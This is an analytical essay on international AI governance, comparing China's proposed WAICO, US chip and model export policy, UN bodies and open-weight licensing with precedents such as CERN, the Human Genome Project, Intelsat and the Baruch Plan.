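The best argument for WAICO is that existing bodies leave out most of the world. *In Global AI Governance, Action Is What Matters*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (2026), says that developing countries are badly under-represented. A UN advisory body similarly found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. This is good evidence for a wider forum, but not that China should lead it.

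China also objects to what its officials and scholars call technology blockades, mainly American export controls on advanced chips. Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, argues that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. But if the controls have failed, they have also harmed developing countries less than the word "blockade" implies. The complaint is more convincing about chips than about open-weight models, which any country can download.

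Critics think China wants WAICO for the influence it will bring. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Basu also says China regards AI governance as a way to entrench state control. Chatham House similarly notes that when Chinese officials insist on "human control" of AI, in practice they mean control by Communist Party bodies.

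Dependence on Chinese systems is a separate worry. Basu points to the Digital Silk Road, under which Chinese companies such as Huawei built telecommunications networks in Asia, Africa and Latin America, giving Beijing leverage over how countries used them and, allegedly, opportunities to spy. A Chinese language model might also censor material on the right to protest wherever people used it. In *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative to Western AI*, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine calls access to Chinese AI a tool of long-term influence. Ukraine is not neutral about an organisation that Russia has joined, but its point about influence does not depend on its view of Russia.

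The comparison with telecommunications fits hosted services and data centres better than downloaded models, because users can retrain a model they have downloaded. The American company Perplexity did this in early 2025 to remove political censorship from DeepSeek's R1. But users can correct only the biases they notice, and a ministry with two engineers will notice fewer than Perplexity did.

Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. Two months later 29 countries signed, so that judgement no longer holds for WAICO. Basu also observed that these countries deal with China, the EU and the United States at once and take what suits them, which has held up better. Many have practical reasons for taking Chinese AI. Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project told The Star, in *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025), that it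 would appeal to lower-income countries without the computing and power for systems like OpenAI's. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, told Eco-Business for *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, "We don’t have to put everything under a geopolitical lens." Xue is right that a country can join for the training alone, but we can infer little from that about why China invited it.

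### The American stack

American officials talk more about exports than about public goods. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The stack includes everything from chips to finished applications, and Krishnan named chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. According to Basu, the administration's AI Action Plan also relies on exported infrastructure to spread American standards, and treats international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence.

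The United States has its own coalitions. Pax Silica, whose members include Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, aims to secure the supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. In June 2026, 35 countries endorsed an American statement on AI opportunities, nearly as many as have signed up to WAICO. The two numbers don't allow a fair comparison of support, because endorsing a statement commits a country to less than joining an organisation with dues.

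American leaders most often cite competition as their reason for opposing strong regulation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made clear that winning the AI race was the priority and that safety worries were a hindrance. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Earlier that month he had accepted guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

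That condition is a good argument against restraint by one country alone, but a much weaker one against a verified treaty that also binds China. If adequate verification does not exist, as an American official could reply, that is a reason to develop it. The US government has instead been cutting staff and funding for cyber diplomacy.

The United States is more candid than China in one respect, because it presents its chips as products for sale rather than as gifts. Buyers may get better systems than any they could download. But their access depends on American permission, which the US government can withdraw quickly, as it did in June 2026 with an order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

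On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that many American firms, both start-ups and large companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

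The risk depends on how a firm uses the model. Using a service hosted in China sends data there, but a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own computers need not send any. The model may still have hidden flaws, because testers cannot examine every way it might behave, and the firm still relies on a Chinese developer for the next version. The chairs' worry about dependence is much the same as Basu's about Chinese technology in poorer countries and Chinese officials' about American chips.

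Their remedy has a competitive motive, but it would have the United States supply more of a true public good, because Chinese laboratories could download the American models too.

### What the United Nations can decide

The UN can include every country, which neither WAICO nor an American coalition can yet do. Its powers over AI are slight.

In 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data or skills. The advisers had no power to make binding decisions and no money to distribute. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted terms for the panel and the dialogue.

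The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess existing research and report on it every year. The Assembly asked them for findings relevant to policy but not for instructions to governments. They cannot inspect a laboratory, stop the release of a model or pay for a country's data centre, but their published reports are public goods in the strict sense. A ministry with no AI specialists may gain more from a reliable summary than from a few places on a training course.

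The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations. NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. Child protection stood out among the recurring themes. The co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities at the next session, in New York in May 2027.

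Such understandings would not be laws. According to NYU CIC, including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder. Magliveras is more critical, arguing that none of the UN's initiatives can produce binding rules and that governments are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He therefore thinks that if WAICO did produce binding principles, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its own discussions. Basu fears that diplomacy, rather than law, could lead to a similar outcome. Governments that worry about Chinese influence could make the UN process more effective, so that it depends less on drafts from elsewhere.

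The other weakness is funding. Zeng and colleagues list a report by the Secretary-General on "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI skills and infrastructure. A government can welcome a voluntary fund but leave others to pay into it. For now, the UN provides knowledge and a place to negotiate, while the countries and companies that own chips decide how much of the technology to share.

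### Company missions and licence terms

OpenAI used the language of public goods years before Xi's speech. In its 2018 charter, it promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and committed to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". These goods were mostly published research. OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future, though it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

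OpenAI therefore did not break its charter merely by becoming more secretive, but its hosted models are club goods. Since July 2024 it has blocked access to its developer interface from China and other countries it does not support, and its terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with the stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, imposes a similar restriction. A company may need such terms to earn back what it spent, but they limit who benefits from its models and how.

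In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted product. Giving away a weaker model attracts developers and goodwill without much reducing sales of the best one.

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the more ambitious argument that open release would give more people access to AI and prevent a few companies from concentrating power. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not rely on selling access to models for its income. The licence for Llama 3.1, which came out with the essay, required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, to get Meta's permission. Almost everyone else could use the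 model freely.

By 2026 the argument had shifted towards rivalry with China. Chatham House reports that Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open-source AI so that it could compete with Chinese models. Nvidia, which profits when more people run models on its chips, has also released open models. The weights are no less useful to those who download them, but these examples suggest that companies release models most freely when doing so helps them sell something else. A change of business model could therefore end the supply.

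### Who controls an "open" model?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that the word "open" hides how little control a company gives up. They accept that open AI can offer transparency and let people reuse and adapt a model. But building a large model also takes compute, data, human labour and software tools, and a few companies dominate several of these. Outside developers who improve an open model may strengthen the company that released it, because their work fits its tools and products. Companies can also point to openness when they lobby against regulation.

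In *AI for the common good*, published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, University College Dublin sociologist Edemilson Paraná (2026) calls for public or shared provision of computing capacity, research networks, some datasets and general-purpose models. Paraná notes that AI draws on generations of public research, creative work and data from all over the world, while ownership of the most advanced systems remains concentrated. In Paraná's view, a country that can only download what others choose to release remains a consumer.

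Running an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, takes many chips. Training a successor takes far more chips, as well as data that open-weight developers usually don't release.

Yet most users never need to own the chips. Any cloud company with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, and competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A hospital in Nairobi that is refused by one company can go to another. It has no such protection with a closed model, which only the owner can license. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) also lists broader access and easier adaptation among the distinctive benefits of open models.

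Both sides can be right because they are talking about different kinds of control. Free weights reduce a developer's power over people who use its current model, but do little to limit its power to decide what the next model will be like or whether to share it. A school that wants a tutor in its own language mainly needs a model it can use, while a government that wants a say in the direction of AI would gain more from Paraná's shared computing capacity than from free weights.

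### Telling provision from influence

A self-interested offer can still be sincere. In Olson's theory, the group member with the most to gain may supply a public good for selfish reasons, and the others still benefit. A better test is whether recipients could keep the benefit after a quarrel with the provider. Another is whether the provider keeps sharing when doing so requires a sacrifice, since one that only wanted influence would stop then.

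China's open-weight models pass the first part of the test, because a government that fell out with Beijing could keep running its copies of Kimi or Qwen. The second part is still undecided, because Chinese companies have mostly been catching up so far, and free models have helped them win users from American rivals. If Chinese models took the lead and Beijing still let foreigners download the best of them, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. A ban on foreign downloads would count against it, unless officials could point to a specific danger and restricted Chinese users as well.

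WAICO does less well so far. Its members would keep the skills they gained from training, but they could lose hosted services, Chinese funding and access to the centres. The agreement gives members votes, which will have proved effective once members have outvoted China on a matter it cares about and China has complied. Teaching engineers to run models from several countries, not only Chinese ones, would be an earlier sign and an easy one for China to give.

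OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its open-weight models pass the first part, since the company cannot take them back. Its best models fail it, but safety may be a good reason to keep a dangerous model closed, so refusing to release one is not evidence of bad faith. The ban on using its models' answers to develop competitors is more revealing, because it applies even if the competing model would be harmless, so safety cannot fully explain it. OpenAI could keep its most capable models closed and still let others learn from the answers of its older ones, though it would lose some sales.

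## Precedents from shared science and satellites

WAICO has barely begun, and Chinese laboratories have been releasing strong free models for only a few years, so nobody knows how well either kind of sharing would survive a serious dispute. Older international projects offer more evidence. European governments founded the physics laboratory CERN in the 1950s, the United States and its allies founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, and scientists from six countries sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003. For each project we can ask who paid, who could use the results, who tried to free-ride or take control, and what stopped them or failed to.

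### CERN

CERN builds particle accelerators that most of its members could not afford alone. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. If three members have incomes of 600, 300 and 100 and the year's costs are 50, they pay 30, 15 and 5. The members can vote to cap any member's share. A cap of 50% would cut the largest payment to 25 and raise the other two to 18.75 and 6.25. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

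The convention also discourages free-riding. A country that joins late must help pay for equipment that earlier members have already bought, and its payment reduces their contributions. A country loses its vote if it owes more than its total dues for the current year and the one before, unless the other members agree that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

Countries outside CERN can free-ride on its research. CERN's convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so a physicist in a country that pays nothing can read them all, at no cost to the members. Members keep paying because membership brings benefits that outsiders lack, such as a vote on which machines to build.

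The convention also says that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it forbids staff to take instructions from any government. However, it lets members withhold their own information if sharing it would harm their security. This exception matters little in particle physics, but the same wording in an AI treaty could cover most of what the other members wanted to know.

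No host country has had much reason to seize CERN. Because CERN publishes its results, Switzerland already gets nearly all their value. The laboratory would also be of little use without the foreign physicists who run its experiments. In 1993, CERN gave away the software for its most valuable by-product, the World Wide Web, before most people could guess what it would be worth.

Governments would be far more tempted to take sole control of a shared advanced AI model than of CERN. Much of the model's value to a government could come from having it when rivals did not, and a small staff could keep it running. CERN's peaceful history is therefore weak evidence of how governments would behave if they shared such a model.

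CERN is a better precedent for joint research whose results everyone may read. Ho and colleagues cite it in proposing an "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warn that the project might not get enough access to those models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. CERN avoids the access problem because it owns its accelerators, whereas a safety project would have to study models that belong to companies.

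### The Bermuda rule

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing in the Human Genome Project. Laboratories in Germany, France, Japan and later China also took part. This funding pattern resembles Olson's privileged group, in which a few members value a good highly enough to supply it for everyone.

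In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. They agreed that laboratories should release stretches of DNA longer than 1,000 bases (the "letters" of the genetic code) as soon as possible, preferably within a day. Finished sequences would go straight to public databases. The previous American policy had allowed six months.

John Sulston and Robert Waterston brought the idea of sharing data early from research on a tiny worm, where it helped laboratories catch mistakes and avoid repeating one another's work. In human genetics, early release also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet knew, because a patent requires something new. Another aim was to stop the large sequencing centres from gaining a "privileged position" in using and controlling the data, and publishing every night limited their head start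 to a day at most.

Some leading scientists objected to daily release. The geneticist Maynard Olson thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machines were working. Many centres missed the daily target, and in 1997 some were still releasing data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe daily release as partly an aspiration, though it did establish that scientists should share data long before publishing papers about it.

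The German government planned to let the scientists keep its data confidential for up to six months, then give eight companies three months of privileged access before the public. The companies paid for an agency to handle patents and licences, but not for any sequencing. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes the Bermuda principles as ruling out this kind of privileged "first sight or use".

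In March 1997 the heads of the American programme wrote to the German ministry that a country with such restrictions was not participating in the project. By the 1998 meeting, Germany had lifted the restrictions for its sequencing laboratories. The Americans could not have shut German scientists out of public databases, but membership of the consortium was excludable, and they used it to protect the supply of data. The threat was credible because the two main funders could have finished the genome without Germany. A group that shares AI safety research could use the same method, but only against laboratories that value belonging to it.

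The daily release rule was the same for everyone, but it threatened European companies' patents more than those of American companies. American law allowed inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after publication, while many other countries allowed no such delay. The countries that press hardest for openness may therefore give up less than others.

### Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, who had worked on the public project, announced a private rival, later named Celera. It planned to sequence the genome in three years, sell subscriptions to its database and patent some genes. It would release data every three months instead of every day. When critics complained, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

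Celera could use everything the public project released, and about 60% of the data in its draft genome came from this competitor. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, so scientists have to cover the genome several times over before they can piece it together. Celera's draft used enough public data to cover the genome 7.5 times and enough of its own to cover it 5.1 times, according to the Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*.

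The Sanger Institute was part of the public project, but Celera did not deny using the project's data. It said that the data had saved it time and about $60 million, and that its own method would have worked without them. Eric Lander, a leader of the public project, said that Celera's method had not worked (California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*).

The public project had accepted this kind of free-riding in advance, and Celera's use of the data left no less for anyone else. But Celera could add public data to its own database and sell access to the combination, while the public project could not add Celera's data to its own. A company that builds on open-weight models but keeps its improvements to itself has a similar advantage.

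Celera failed to keep control of the genome because the public project carried on. Some politicians and commentators asked why taxpayers should fund work that a company would do sooner, and a House of Representatives committee held a hearing on the question in June 1998. But the Wellcome Trust increased its funding for the project, which concentrated the work in five large centres, adopted the same machines as Celera and brought its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003. By then, every gene in Celera's draft was in the public domain. The competition also helped the public by getting the whole genome finished sooner.

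*We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (Coral, 2024) recommends the genome project as a model for AI and calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy. The genome project shows that a well-funded public rival can prevent a monopoly. But its task was finite, and once it had sequenced a gene, nobody needed to pay for that sequence again. A public AI developer would have to keep matching new models indefinitely.

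### What Celera's terms cost

For up to two years, 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known today were available only on Celera's terms. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it in non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory.

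In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams studied whether these terms slowed later work. She first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. Diagnostic tests using the gene were available for 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

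That comparison is not entirely fair, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's were probably less promising on average. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. Papers about a gene became more frequent in the first year after it entered the public domain and stayed more frequent afterwards.

A further test used only Celera's genes, comparing the 1,047 that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it re-sequenced in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Scientists soon published about as many papers a year on one group as on the other, but they continued to know less about how the genes freed in 2003 affected people's traits and diseases. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of about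 one year's research for each extra year under Celera's terms.

Across the tests, Williams estimates that the terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Scientists may have spent some of that effort on other genes, so the loss to science as a whole could be smaller. The study also leaves out any benefit from Celera's entry into the race. If the prospect of selling data sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, the public may have gained overall.

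Williams suggests several reasons why even short-lived restrictions deterred people. A company that asked Celera for a licence had to reveal its idea to a potential competitor. Some academics were unsure what the terms allowed, and one did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. AI companies' terms could have similar effects, especially where they forbid customers to use a model's answers to build competing products. However, the 20% to 30% estimate does not apply directly to AI, because a DNA sequence is fairly harmless, whereas restrictions on a dangerous model may be meant to slow down what people do with it.

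### Was Japan a free-rider?

In the 1980s many Americans complained that Japanese companies turned basic research funded by American taxpayers into profitable products, while Japan paid for too little basic science of its own. The dispute reached genetics in 1989, when James Watson, who led the American genome programme, accused the Japanese government of being stingy in funding genome research and threatened to make it difficult for Japan to obtain data and research materials.

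The accusation was at best partly fair. Japan may have paid less than it could afford, but it had funded work on automated sequencing since 1981, and that work's leading advocate, Akiyoshi Wada, had visited the United States in 1986 to promote an international genome project. Japanese laboratories later sequenced much of chromosomes 21 and 22.

Watson's threat would have worked better for materials than for data. Somebody has to prepare and mail a DNA sample, and that person can refuse. But one of the world's three main DNA databases was in Japan, and all three exchanged their contents daily, so the United States would have had to break up the exchange to keep public data from Japanese scientists.

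The complaint also combined two grievances, free-riding on American research and sales lost to Japanese companies. Japanese scientists could read an American paper without depriving Americans of it, but Japanese companies that used the research well could take customers from American ones. Higher Japanese spending on research would have answered the charge of free-riding but not the complaint about lost sales. American complaints about Chinese AI companies often combine the same two grievances.

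### Who could block what at Intelsat

Intelsat had much more commercial value than CERN, and free-riding was less of a problem because its main product was excludable. A country that did not pay got no satellite service. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they got a share of the profits and free access to the organisation's inventions and technical data. The paper recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project.

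The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it chose an international one, largely to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which planned to serve mainly rich countries. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system.

Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so no decision could pass against its wishes. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

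The other founders had 39.9% between them. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, which left 31.4% for the Europeans. The table shows what each group could do if all its members voted together.

| Group voting against the United States | When 12.5% extra is needed | When 8.5% extra is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Can block, because the other allies supply only 8.5% | Cannot block, because the other allies supply exactly 8.5% |
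| Canada, Australia and Japan | Cannot block, because Europe can supply 12.5% | Cannot block, because Europe can supply 8.5% |
| Europe and any one of the three | Can block | Can block |

A united Europe could therefore delay the United States on budgets and contracts for 60 days, but it needed Canada, Australia or Japan to block it permanently. The United States had insisted on including those three in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

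Europe's power to block would also shrink as more countries joined. The founders' shares fell in proportion to make room for new members, so by the time the American share reached 50.5%, newcomers would hold about 16% of the votes, enough to supply the extra 12.5% without European support. Members took most decisions unanimously, so the voting record is weak evidence of how much influence the allies had.

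The allies' greatest weakness was their lack of an alternative to Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Until 1979 they also had no rocket that could carry a communications satellite to the high orbit Intelsat used, and from 1965 the United States refused to launch competing ones. American control of scarce launch capacity protected US dominance at least as well as American votes did.

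### How the United States lost its majority

The 1964 agreement was temporary, and the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much of the system Americans used, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. It also created a procedure for members to set up separate satellite systems.

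A dominant country can thus give up its majority peacefully. But the United States had promised this in exchange for control in the early years, when members would choose what kind of satellite to use and which countries it would reach. By 1969 Intelsat had global coverage, with the design Washington preferred. Everyone had also expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would have made the original terms harder to defend. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to make a similar bargain over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

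Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade, while a Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small. Members' own systems then began to compete with Intelsat, first within single countries and, from the 1980s, across regions. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete as well. Fibre-optic cables, which crossed the Atlantic from 1988, hurt Intelsat more, taking most of its telephone business in the following decade.

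Intelsat's rules did not let it charge poor countries more than rich ones, and competition made those equal terms harder to maintain. Suppose a call costs 1 unit on a busy route and 5 on a remote one, and three quarters of calls use the busy route. A single price of 2 covers the total cost. But a competitor that serves only the busy route can charge 1.5 and take the customers whose payments subsidised the remote route. A joint AI project that charged every country the same price would have this problem if members could buy from cheaper rivals.

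With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win friends. Rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its monopoly had ended because others could eventually build competing satellites and cables. An AI project that banned rival development would prevent such competition, and one that gained a decisive lead might keep its monopoly even if rivals were free to compete.

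### Commercial value, military value and copying

The three projects differ most in how much money and military power were at stake and how easily outsiders could copy what they produced.

| Case | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Low, with rare exceptions such as the web | Very low | Results easy, accelerators hard |
| Human genome | High, but mostly after further research | Low | Very easy once released |
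| Intelsat | High from the start | Moderate | Hard until members had their own rockets, satellites and cables |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Very high | Model weights easy once outsiders have them, chips hard |

Commercial value attracted both contributors and rivals. Nobody tried to take over CERN's results, but Celera tried to sell the genome and Intelsat's members eventually competed with it. Intelsat could also offer its members a return on their money, which a laboratory that gives everything away cannot do. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. A larger market makes it easier to compensate every member of a joint project, but also makes cheating more profitable.

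Intelsat also coped with military interest in its technology, partly because armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications. Civilian and military uses would be harder to separate with AI, because the same model can serve both. A treaty could easily ban military work, as CERN's convention does, but inspectors would have to examine how members used the model as well as the model itself.

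Intelsat could make countries pay because it could cut off those that fell behind. The genome project had no such power, because anyone could copy its data once they were public. A joint AI project that offered only hosted access could also cut off countries that didn't pay, but it would lose that power if someone leaked the weights. CERN, the genome project and Intelsat never had to protect a dangerous product that one employee could copy, because the first two published their results on purpose and nobody could steal Intelsat's satellites.

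## Precedents from nuclear technology

Governments tried two ways of sharing nuclear technology, which was both dangerous and valuable. In 1946 they negotiated over whether to give an international body control of everything that could lead to a bomb. After those talks failed, they shared civilian uses such as power stations and medical isotopes in return for promises not to build weapons. The first attempt is the closest precedent for a joint project to build advanced AI, and the second is the closest precedent for sharing AI's benefits.

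### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a committee for a plan to control the technology. The committee was led by Dean Acheson, a senior department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants drafted most of the plan.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Its consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them can also serve civilian purposes. Under the plan, countries could still carry out safer work,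 such as medical research, under licence. Inspectors would have an easier job, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

The report acknowledged that a UN guard could not hold a plant against the army of the surrounding country, so it proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The report estimated that the government would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond. Spreading AI data centres across countries could create a similar balance, but other countries would have less time to respond, because a government that seized a data centre with a working model inside could use the model the same day.

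The plan also relied on a technical fix that did not work. Oppenheimer's group hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it could be used for power but not for bombs. The group admitted in its report that a skilled country might reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. Refusal training, a similar fix for AI models, can also be reversed when a model's weights are public.

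### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the earlier report, which had deliberately omitted it. In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, on 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no great power should be able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe find other changes, including a larger role for private companies in mining and refining uranium.

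Much of the later argument was about the veto, but critics at the time thought it hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the UN's voting rules. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan five days after Baruch's speech.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
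|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | A UN authority owns mines and plants | A UN authority owns or manages the dangerous plants | States promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end of a negotiated transition | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

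The harder question was who would go first. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium but let the United States keep making bombs until the controls worked. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have had both its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had reliably checked what the Soviet Union was building. Henry Wallace, the US Commerce Secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its research and its secrecy about its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

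This imbalance predated Baruch. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and it reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

### Would Stalin have accepted a fairer plan?

In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In December ten of the Commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the rejection much as Molotov did, and conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's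 lead.

Molotov had a good case, given the order of the steps. But the evidence suggests that Joseph Stalin would have rejected more equal terms too. If so, American dominance does not explain the failure. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given it up. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Stalin's actions at the time.

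Sovereignty was a separate obstacle. Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that Stalin was unwilling to accept a plan that limited it. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to a press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. That objection would have applied even if both sides had disarmed on the same day. The Soviet Union had proposed international inspection in November 1946, but only after one of its scientific advisers warned that the country appeared to oppose all verification.

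Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a substantial concession.

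Secrecy made American officials less willing to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, controlled much of the information and convinced Truman that the monopoly would last for many years. Scientists who expected the Soviet Union to catch up quickly could not argue their case properly under the secrecy rules. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Secrecy also misled the American armed forces. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but even at the end of that year the country had only about seven.

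Domestic politics also hurt the talks. In February 1946, news of Soviet spying reduced public support for sharing control, and Truman picked Baruch to please Congress rather than for any knowledge of the subject. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. The imbalance made Baruch's terms easy to reject, but Stalin's bomb programme and refusal to admit inspectors would probably have defeated a fairer offer too. This conclusion comes from a single case, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet side.

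### Atoms for Peace and the non-proliferation bargain

By December 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons. That month, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but it never became the large store of fuel that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. The agency's two main jobs are to help countries use nuclear technology and to check that they are not using it for weapons.

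The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members that had this technology to help them develop it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Non-nuclear members have complained ever since that the disarmament promise is much vaguer than their own.

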